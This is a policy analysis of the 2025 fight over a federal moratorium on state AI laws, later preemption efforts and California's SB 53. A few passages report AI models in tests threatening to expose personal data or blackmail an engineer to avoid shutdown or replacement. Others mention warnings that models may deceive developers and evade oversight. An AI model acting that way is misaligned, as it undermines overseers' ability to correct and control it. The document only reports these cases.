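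Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, solved the problem by making the ban a condition of funding in his committee's version, released in early June. States that wanted additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas, would have to observe a "temporary pause" on AI rules. The Daily Signal's *‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement* reported that the parliamentarian accepted this condition on 22 June.

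The two sides disagreed about how much money a state would give up. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Senate text affected only a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it held all $42 billion of BEAD money hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Critics argued that a state that took any of the new money and later enforced an AI law could lose broadband grants it had already won.

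Split equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each. California, which had 20 AI laws by The Markup's count, could easily have turned that down. An equal share of $42 billion is $840 million, which few governors could refuse.

### The votes needed to remove it

The Republicans' narrow majorities gave individual members a lot of power. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill in May without knowing that it contained the moratorium. On 3 June she said she would have voted no had she known, and would vote no when the bill came back from the Senate unless the moratorium was removed, NOTUS reported. Had she voted no in May, the bill would have failed. The House later passed the Senate's version, which did not include the moratorium, by 218 votes to 214. She and one other supporter could have defeated that version by switching their votes, since a tied bill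 fails.

In the Senate, an amendment to take the moratorium out needed a simple majority. If all 47 Democrats voted for it (counting the two independents who sit with them), three Republicans would bring it to 50–50, and a tied amendment fails unless the vice president votes for it. Four Republicans would give it 51 votes without him. JD Vance, the vice president, had said he could "go both ways" on the moratorium, because he disliked California's rules but wanted to protect Nashville's musicians. His remark appears in The Daily Signal's *Could Artificial Intelligence Regulation Fight Doom ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’?*

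By the end of June, at least four Republican senators had opposed the moratorium at some point: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Susan Collins of Maine. Four was the minimum needed to defeat it if every Democrat and independent also voted against it. Rick Scott of Florida might have been a fifth. He would not say how he would vote but said he "likes states' rights", according to a news report reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025).

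Republican state officials also pressed their senators. Seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on 27 June asking them to remove the moratorium from a bill the governors otherwise supported. Their states had 32 of the 53 Republican senators. One of those senators, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, publicly supported the moratorium even though his governor signed the letter.

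### Blackburn's deal with Cruz

Blackburn had long wanted federal laws on children's online safety and privacy. She had said Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a federal law to replace the states' rules, according to the National Law Review. She also had a Tennessee law to protect, the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise over the last weekend of June. It would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. With Blackburn on his side, the known Republican opponents fell to three, one short of the number needed to defeat the moratorium. Cruz said later that the deal would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it terrific. "Easily" may be an exaggeration, since Scott or someone else could have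 become the fourth opponent, but the vote count supports his claim that it would have passed.

The deal had a serious flaw, because a state law on the list of exceptions would escape the moratorium only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. For example, a state might require companion chatbots to check users' ages and refuse sexual conversations with children. As a child-safety law, this would appear to be exempt. But it would impose costs on chatbots that other software does not bear, and a company could argue in court that this was disproportionate. An old fraud statute would pass the test, but the moratorium had never much threatened such laws.

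More than 130 organisations objected to the Blackburn-Cruz AI moratorium amendment within a day. They argued that laws written for problems created by AI "burden AI systems by design", in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, thought the moratorium would apply even to the ELVIS Act. Cantwell called the amendment a giveaway to technology companies.

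Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of 30 June and joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. Her statement thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the text could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She repeated that Congress should pass its own protections first. She had given this reason before the deal, which makes it more credible than one offered only afterwards. She also had an interest in state power, because she announced a run for governor of Tennessee that August.

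None of her stated reasons concerns AGI. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse. According to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), his list of those who hated the moratorium included China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but not the Republican governors. The reported names include no AI scientists.

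### What 99–1 measures

Blackburn's amendment consisted of the words "Strike section 40012". The Senate passed it 99–1 after four in the morning on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of amendments.

By then the result was no longer in doubt. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how anyone voted, and that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Supporters of the moratorium then had to choose between voting with the majority and going on record against state laws that protect children. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. Rounds and Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who had both told NOTUS in June that they supported the moratorium, also voted to strike it.

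By Chockler and Halpern's formula, each aye scores only 1/49, because 48 others would have had to switch before it became decisive. Blackburn's decision a few hours earlier was the one that mattered. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the moratorium had looked that same night as though it might survive.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the provision, against 99 to remove it. Two days earlier, he had said that his decision not to seek re-election gave him "pure freedom" to vote as he saw fit, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Other supporters might have voted with him if they too had been leaving. Cruz's allies evidently saw no benefit in being on record for the moratorium, even though the president had liked the compromise.

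### The reasons opponents gave

The opponents all objected to the same few paragraphs, so their statements are easy to compare. A dash in the table means the statements compared do not use that kind of argument. Inside Privacy reports that forty state attorneys general opposed the July moratorium. The attorneys general's reasons in the table come from a letter that 36 of them sent in November against the second attempt, as summarised by NAAG (2025), their national association.

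| Who | States' rights | Present harm | Pace or unknown future | Catastrophe or AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | States have acted where Congress has not | Children; artists' voices and likenesses; conservatives | – | – |
| Josh Hawley | States should be free to try different rules | Deepfake pornography; children online | – | – |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | The moratorium destroys federalism | Lost jobs; property rights | Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years | AI's own creators do not know whether it will kill everyone |
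| 17 Republican governors | States are "laboratories of democracy" | Explicit fakes; misuse of likeness; undisclosed chatbots | AI will change work and daily life over the next decade | – |
| Attorneys general | States should be able to devise their own protections | Scams; deepfakes; harmful conversations with children and the elderly | AI threats are "rapidly evolving" | – |

States' rights and present harm appear in every row of the table, and catastrophe in only one. The dashes in Hawley's row are the most surprising, because he had questioned Amodei and Bengio in 2023, and three months after the vote he and Blumenthal introduced the bill whose opening clause refers to human-level AI. His arguments against the moratorium were about federalism and children. In The Washington Stand, he conceded that some states probably had "crazy" AI rules and said that tolerating them was the point of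 federalism. He may have worried about AGI but chosen an argument that more Republicans would accept, as the senators in Grose and colleagues' experiment chose reasons to suit their readers.

Greene's statements are the best evidence that warnings of catastrophe reached a member whose vote could have mattered. "Creators of AI even say they don't know if AI will kill us all," she told Caldwell, the Daily Signal's reporter, on 4 June. FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill over AI* reports that on another occasion she mentioned Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now," she wrote after the Senate vote.

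That sentence combines an argument about who should make the rules with one about what AI might do. The second is not quite the imminent-AGI argument, because Greene said that nobody knew what AI would be in one, five or ten years. It is also unclear whether fear of AI changed her vote, since either argument would probably have been enough for her. She described states' rights as a red line and said she would have no part in destroying them.

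Organisations concerned with advanced AI mostly argued from present harm too. Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked the Blackburn–Cruz text over its effects on children's safety and on musicians. Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, campaigned alongside child-safety groups about deepfakes and sexualised chatbots. Worry about AGI may therefore have motivated some of the people working against the moratorium without appearing in the opposition's letters. But the coalition was far larger than these groups. Other opponents included the Teamsters, the NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals and Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

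### Whether ten years was too long

The rapid pace of AI development is an easy argument to make against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News. A group of hardline conservatives told Republican senators that Congress "does not fully understand the implications" of AI. Nobody in 2015 could have written sensible rules for ChatGPT, and that is reason enough to distrust a law that keeps the rules of 2025 in place until 2035.

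In a New York Times op-ed on 5 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for a ten-year moratorium. He believed it could change the world fundamentally "within two years; in 10 years, all bets are off", as quoted by Quartz. He thought a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the states unable to act and the country with no national policy. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead. He also described a test in which Anthropic's latest model threatened to expose someone's personal information to avoid being shut down, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years*.

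The quoted passages do not use the term AGI, but two years is a short timeline for fundamental change, so the op-ed was closer to the imminent-AGI argument than Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony was. Amodei was also arguing against his apparent interests, because Anthropic would have had fewer rules to follow under a moratorium. But Greene and Hawley had declared their opposition by 3 June, before the op-ed appeared. Paul's opposition became public a week after it, so the timing does not rule out that the op-ed influenced him.

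Reactions to the compromise suggest that the length of the ban was not the main objection. Blackburn accepted a cut from ten years to five, together with the exceptions, and when she withdrew she complained about the language rather than the length. The groups that condemned the deal on 30 June also concentrated on other issues, namely the burden clause and the lack of federal rules.

Amodei expected fundamental change by the middle of 2027. A ten-year moratorium would have lasted until the middle of 2035 and a five-year one until the middle of 2030, so the shorter term made very little difference on his forecast. Anyone who believed his forecast should have rejected both. Blackburn's willingness to accept five years suggests that she was not thinking on his timescale.

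Unlike the imminent-AGI argument, the pace argument therefore gave Greene, the state legislators and the governors an objection that conservatives with no interest in AGI could repeat. It probably widened the opposition and helped make a ten-year moratorium indefensible, which may be why Cruz offered five years. There is no good evidence that it decided the Senate vote, where the last obstacle was whether Tennessee could still protect its children and singers.

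### The case for the moratorium

Supporters had a better case than the 99–1 vote suggests. AI companies sell the same product in every state, and Altman told Cruz's committee in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025. States enacted 131 of them, about one in nine.

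Some of the conflicts are real. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the CCIA's chief executive, pointed to online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He argued that such conflicts hurt small companies most, because they might have to withdraw from some states.

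Rounds told NOTUS that he liked local control and thought of the states as laboratories, but that for AI "it simply is not workable". He also admitted that states were acting because Congress had not.

The weak point in the case for the moratorium was that it would have removed state rules in 2025 in exchange for federal rules that nobody had written. Greene said she had not yet read the promised federal bill. Blackburn and Amodei made the same objection, and Congress's record on privacy and frontier models gave them little reason to expect it to write those rules.

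Supporters' other main argument was competition with China. Johnson said that heavy regulation by "deep blue states" might weaken the country's position against its enemies, and that some of the analysis behind this view was classified. Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama who was still reviewing the moratorium's text, told Privacy Daily that Congress should do nothing that might stop the United States from winning the AI race.

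The China argument is much stronger if AGI is near. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and state rules delay them by three months. If AI is an ordinary industry, American companies sell slightly worse products for a while and can make up the lost time later. If AGI is two years away, and the first country to build it can use it to speed up its own research, the United States has lost half of a possibly decisive lead and may never regain it. So someone convinced by Bengio that human-level AI could arrive in five years might support the moratorium, for the same reason that von der Leyen and Schumer treated rapid change as a reason to invest.

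Johnson and Britt gave no date for AGI in these remarks, so the remarks are not evidence that they had imminent AGI in mind. Fear of falling behind China in an important industry would explain their remarks equally well.

The argument also fitted the proposal badly. In June 2025 no state had a law in force on training frontier models. Newsom had vetoed California's bill, and Governor Hochul had not yet signed New York's. The laws that the moratorium would have suspended, such as an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, did little to slow research. Supporters could reply that it is best to block a harmful law before a state passes it, but that would justify a narrow ban on state rules for training large models, which might not have troubled Blackburn. The 17 governors accepted that the country was competing with China but still objected to sacrificing "the health, safety,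 and prosperity" of Americans.

### Industry money

The largest AI companies were on the losing side in July. Google and OpenAI favoured taking AI regulation away from the states, according to Insurance Journal's wire report. Anthropic's chief executive opposed this particular moratorium.

Nobody can say exactly how much companies spent on lobbying for it. Federal law requires them to disclose their total lobbying costs every quarter and to list the subjects and bills they lobbied on, but not to divide the cost between bills, still less between the clauses of a thousand-page one. OpenAI's filings show $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 for 2023. Both figures predate the moratorium, and they say more about how quickly the company's Washington operation grew than about this vote. (Election spending, through groups such as the Leading the Future super PAC, is separate from lobbying.)

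In November 2025 the chief economist of the CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, leaving about $39 billion from everything else. The estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

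Company money may help explain how far the moratorium got, but it cannot explain the defeat. The Speaker, the Commerce chairman and some of the richest companies in the world supported the moratorium, and it still lost to a handful of Republicans whose governors, attorneys general and constituents disliked it.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republicans considered adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades and that members are reluctant to vote down. On 18 November Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and complained of "overregulation by the States", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). At the same time, a draft executive order was circulating that would set up a task force to sue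 states over their AI laws.

The opponents were largely the same. More than 270 state lawmakers and the 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress. Justin of Bloomberg Government reported that Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida criticised the plan. Doris Matsui (2025), a Democrat from California, and other members of the House wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose the defence-bill proposal and the draft order.

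Congressional leaders left preemption out of the defence bill, so members never had to vote on it. The procedure was also less favourable than in July, when Republicans could have kept the moratorium without any Democratic votes. A defence bill can be filibustered, so supporters of preemption needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from Democrats. The December failure is therefore weaker evidence of what Republicans thought than the July failure. The same defence act created the Pentagon's steering committee on AGI to prepare the armed forces for it.

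Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to non-deployment funds from the federal broadband program BEAD, the money left over after a state has paid for its networks. Cruz had tried to enact a similar condition in June.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued within days that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state legislature may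 still decide not to pass a new law, to avoid a lawsuit and keep its broadband money.

### Preemption by late 2026

Federal pressure did affect some states in 2026. Fiefia introduced a Utah bill, HB 286, that would have required developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the 2024 act by xAI and the Justice Department.

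In March the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Neither the framework nor the proposed policy statement is a statute.

Congress came closest to a statute with a plan from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June 2026 draft would preempt state laws for three years. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI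 developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their protections for minors and their generally applicable laws.

This is much closer to the narrow ban that the China argument could have justified in 2025. It also shows a limit to what the July vote achieved for frontier regulation. The Blackburn–Cruz deal had exceptions for laws protecting children and musicians but none for laws on catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced protects children's laws while blocking the kind of law Fiefia wanted. State frontier bills survived in 2025 because the moratorium also threatened laws with many more defenders. A preemption bill that leaves those laws alone will not face the same coalition. Even opponents of broad preemption, including Fiefia, think the federal government can properly address catastrophic risks that cross state lines.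 The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force and preempt only weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The prospect of much more capable AI thus entered the federal preemption debate as a reason for specific duties more than a year after the Senate vote.

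The argument about AI's pace had meanwhile become more demanding. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Fiefia, who had called ten years a lifetime in technology, told a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers, on the same panel, expected some movement in Congress but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Butler did not expect a president to sign a federal AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that one would.

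## California's SB 53: signed a year after the veto

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Both bills were by Scott Wiener. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and went to the same governor, but much else had changed by the time Newsom signed SB 53. The new bill required far less of developers. There was also new evidence about what models could do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic, which had cautiously approved of SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and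 Congress had come close to stopping states from regulating AI. Newsom had become one of Trump's most prominent opponents, and a month after signing the bill he told CBS that he would think seriously about running for president.

### The experts' report

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had argued publicly in August 2024 that Wiener's SB 1047 would harm American AI. The group released a draft in March 2025, took comments, and published the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June.

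The group's experts, whom the governor had chosen, concluded that there was more evidence than before that models could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that developers could lose control of them. They said the evidence had grown even since the March draft, partly because of what companies had reported about their own models. They were making the near-term capability argument.

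The group wrote that the opportunity to set up effective rules might not last indefinitely. It was uncertain whether the people who predict the most extreme risks are right, but said that if they are, the consequences of doing nothing now would be very serious. A legislator can accept this reasoning without believing that AGI is near, if the rules impose little burden. Newsom had asked for an analysis of AI's trajectory, and the group mostly recommended ways for the state to gather evidence as the technology developed.

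SB 53 adopted several of those recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis prepared for members before they voted, compares the bill with the report. The group had advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. SB 53 accordingly excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Under the law, a model that repeats a textbook passage about anthrax does not create a catastrophic risk, but one that gives expert help in making a new pathogen may.

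The bill also followed the group in requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting the public report them voluntarily. Like the group, it sought to protect employees who warn of a danger even if no law has been broken. The group had warned that capable systems might learn to deceive their developers and evade oversight, and that testing inside a company therefore needed scrutiny. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from internal use of a model, which may begin long before its public release.

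The final bill departed from the group's advice in two ways. The group favoured independent evaluation of developers' safety practices, but the bill does not require it. The group also cautioned against using company size to decide who must comply, because small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build powerful models. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

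### How the bill grew and shrank

Wiener began with the least controversial parts of SB 1047. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that in March the bill contained only whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and that the Senate committee reviewing the bill had received no opposition. Wiener's office argued that the new federal administration was "shredding the guardrails" on AI.

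He added the duties on developers on 8 July, three weeks after the experts' report and one week after the US Senate struck out the moratorium. Later that month the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill with amendments that required annual outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give a market for AI auditors time to develop. The top fine rose to $10 million, for a developer that knowingly created a risk of death or catastrophe more than once.

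By early September, Wiener had dropped the audits and cut the top fine to $1 million. He had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies keep their assessments of internal use out of public view. According to the privacy committee's analysis, he made these changes because of opponents' concerns.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
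|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Same compute threshold with no minimum cost; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm covered | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
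| Safety plan | Write one before training and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish one of the developer's own design and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a transparency report |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
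| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees could report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner | Protects employees responsible for managing safety risks |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general could sue for damages after harm or an imminent threat | No new liability beyond the fines |
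| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat offences | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Computing providers | Must check customers who could train a covered model | No requirement |

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. For a model at that threshold, the penalty could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

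SB 53 still has some force, because a large developer that breaks its own published plan is breaking the law. But the developer writes the plan, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

In one respect, SB 53 addresses the fears of people who expect AGI more directly than SB 1047 did. Both bills cover serious crimes that a model might commit with little human oversight, but SB 53 adds catastrophic harm from a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because he considered loss of control science fiction, he would have had at least as much reason to veto SB 53.

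### AGI in the committee papers, and the votes

In the analysis that the privacy committee received on 11 September, staff made the imminent-AGI argument more openly than Newsom did in anything he wrote. They told members that companies were racing to build AGI and that "the finish line may not be far away". As evidence, they cited the test results of OpenAI's o3 model and Sam Altman's September 2024 remark that superintelligence, which staff took to mean AGI, might be "a few thousand days" off. They added that Dario Amodei expected it sooner, and in a footnote they referred to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. They also noted that some experts doubted AGI was imminent or even possible.

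Altman's three thousand days is a little over eight years, which would put his forecast in late 2032. The staff used the passage as background but defended the bill's duties by citing weapons, cyberattacks and models that had misbehaved in tests.

The committee approved the bill 12–1 that day. It had approved a stronger version 10–0 in July, so the September passage on AGI is unlikely to have won many votes. The members in favour included the Republican vice-chair, Diane Dixon, and Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had voted against SB 1047 on the floor the year before (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2025).

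The Senate passed the early version 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). All ten Republican senators voted for it, and the three senators who did not vote were Democrats, based on the names in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and Plural Policy's party labels. But that version did not yet require any company to have a safety plan.

The Assembly passed the final version 59–7 on 12 September, with 14 members not voting. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) names the 59, including four Republicans (Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez). The other 55 came from a Democratic caucus of 60, so at most five Democrats did not vote for the bill, compared with 16 on SB 1047. The Legislature's analysis gives an earlier count of 45–7, which suggests that 14 members added their votes after the roll closed. Even the earlier count was four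 votes more than SB 53 needed, whereas SB 1047 had none to spare.

The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29–8 on 13 September. At least five of the eight opponents must have voted for the bill in May, since only three senators had missed that vote. The total is consistent with a vote largely along party lines. The Economic Security Project, whose Californian affiliate co-sponsored the bill, correctly said it had bipartisan support, but few Republicans can be shown to have voted for the version that became law.

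### What the companies asked for

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, it made the pace argument, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that AI's progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. It also said the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to support SB 53, since the bill would require little new of it and would bind its rivals too.

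The committee's analysis lists no position from OpenAI. The company wrote to Newsom in August asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It got a small part of this. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule in place of SB 53's incident reporting requirements if the federal rule is at least as strict, but signing the EU code does not count as compliance.

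Meta did not register a position either. That August it announced a political fund to back Californian candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called the law a positive step.

The trade groups were more openly critical. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. CalChamber, TechNet and the CCIA, whose members include Meta, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. In a joint letter, they thanked him for his changes and asked for more, including better protection for trade secrets, an exemption for models that someone else had substantially modified, and at least 60 days to correct a violation before paying a fine. Wiener didn't grant the 60 days, and when he lowered the fines, he also removed the 30 days that the July version had allowed for the least serious violations.

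In the same letter, the groups complained that SB 53 did not cover dangerous models from small companies, and quoted the experts' caution about company size. This was close to Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. Extending the bill to small companies would have made it much harder to pass, so the groups may not have expected Wiener to agree.

Wiener's coalition had also changed. The Secure AI Project had replaced the political arm of the Center for AI Safety as a sponsor, alongside Encode and Economic Security California Action. Opponents could therefore no longer point to a lead sponsor best known for warning about human extinction. Groups worried about extinction still supported the bill, including the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*.

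### The signing message

Newsom did not have to explain why he signed SB 53. Micheli (2025) notes in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* that the state constitution provides only for veto messages, and that governors use signing messages to state their intentions, direct agencies or ask for further legislation. Signing messages are not binding, and governors write them with an audience in mind.

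In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) gave reasons that were mostly about California's position in the country. Four of his six paragraphs discuss the federal government. He wrote that the state could offer a "blueprint" while there was no national AI policy, and that the law would press Washington to act. He wanted the legislature to align SB 53 with any standards Congress adopts that are at least as protective, so that companies would not face duplicate rules. He called the experts' report a "roadmap" for balancing innovation with public safety.

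Newsom's 2024 veto letter was more alarming than his 2025 signing letter. In 2024 he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In 2025 he referred to "potential risks" and "critical safety incidents" but did not use the word "catastrophe", although the law is about catastrophic risk. Nor did he mention biological weapons, loss of control or AGI. He wrote that SB 53 would give people greater confidence, having warned a year earlier that SB 1047 might give them a false sense of security.

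The press release came a little closer to an argument about timing. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) quotes him saying that the law builds public trust as the technology "rapidly evolves". In the same release, the three leaders of the working group describe AI as being on a "long journey of development", a phrase that someone expecting AGI within two years would be unlikely to use.

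### Better evidence or a cheaper bill

Stronger evidence of near-term danger may have persuaded Newsom to sign SB 53. Another possible explanation is that Wiener had removed most of what made the first bill hard for him to sign.

SB 53 clearly answered only one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, the lack of an empirical study. Its main duties still depend on size, and also on company revenue, a test his own experts had advised against. MultiState (2025), which follows state legislation, points out that SB 53 regulates the developers of models instead of the businesses that deploy them, the reverse of what the veto letter seemed to favour. SB 53 is also harder to update, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas a state agency could have changed SB 1047's compute threshold. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 therefore suggests that his objections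 about size, use and adaptability did not decide the veto.

The experts' report is the best support for the view that evidence mattered. Newsom asked for a study, it found growing evidence of danger, and he signed a bill based on the study. But the committee's analysis contains less new evidence about weapons than one might expect. Its example of an AI system designing 40,000 possible chemical weapons dates from 2022, and its account of students using chatbots to plan a pandemic dates from 2023, so Newsom could have known about both when he vetoed SB 1047. The new evidence in the analysis was mostly about controlling AI systems, such as an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

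The changes to the bill fit the cost explanation better. Wiener strengthened it in July, after the report, and weakened it in September when companies objected, although nothing that summer had made AI look safer. Newsom's office was apparently involved, since Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". It isn't known which cuts, if any, Newsom's staff asked for.

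Newsom's decisions on two bills about children also suggest that the burden on industry affected which bills he signed. In October 2025, he signed SB 243, which requires safeguards for companion chatbots, and vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering such chatbots to children unless they were not foreseeably capable of specified harms. He said AB 1064 might amount to a ban on minors using the products. Both bills were based on present harm, which is the easiest kind to argue to a legislator, but he still rejected the one that the industry found more burdensome.

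A governor's decision can depend on both a bill's burden and the evidence of danger. Suppose he signs a bill when the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the danger is real, exceeds its political and economic burden. Say a strict bill would prevent 300 units of harm and impose a burden of 10, while a light bill would prevent 100 and impose a burden of 1. He would sign the strict bill only if he put the probability above about 3.3%, and the light one if he put it above 1%. A governor who put the probability at 2% in both years would veto the strict bill and sign the light one. So would a governor whose estimate had risen from 0.5% to 2% because of new evidence.

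The governor who believed 2% throughout would have signed the light bill in 2024, and the one who still believed 0.5% would not have. Records from Newsom's office could therefore help settle the question. If his staff were willing in August 2024 to accept a law requiring only safety plans and incident reports, cost is probably the answer. If they opposed any frontier AI law then, and changed their advice in 2025 because of the findings on biological weapons or loss of control, the evidence mattered. It would also help to know who asked Wiener to remove the audits.

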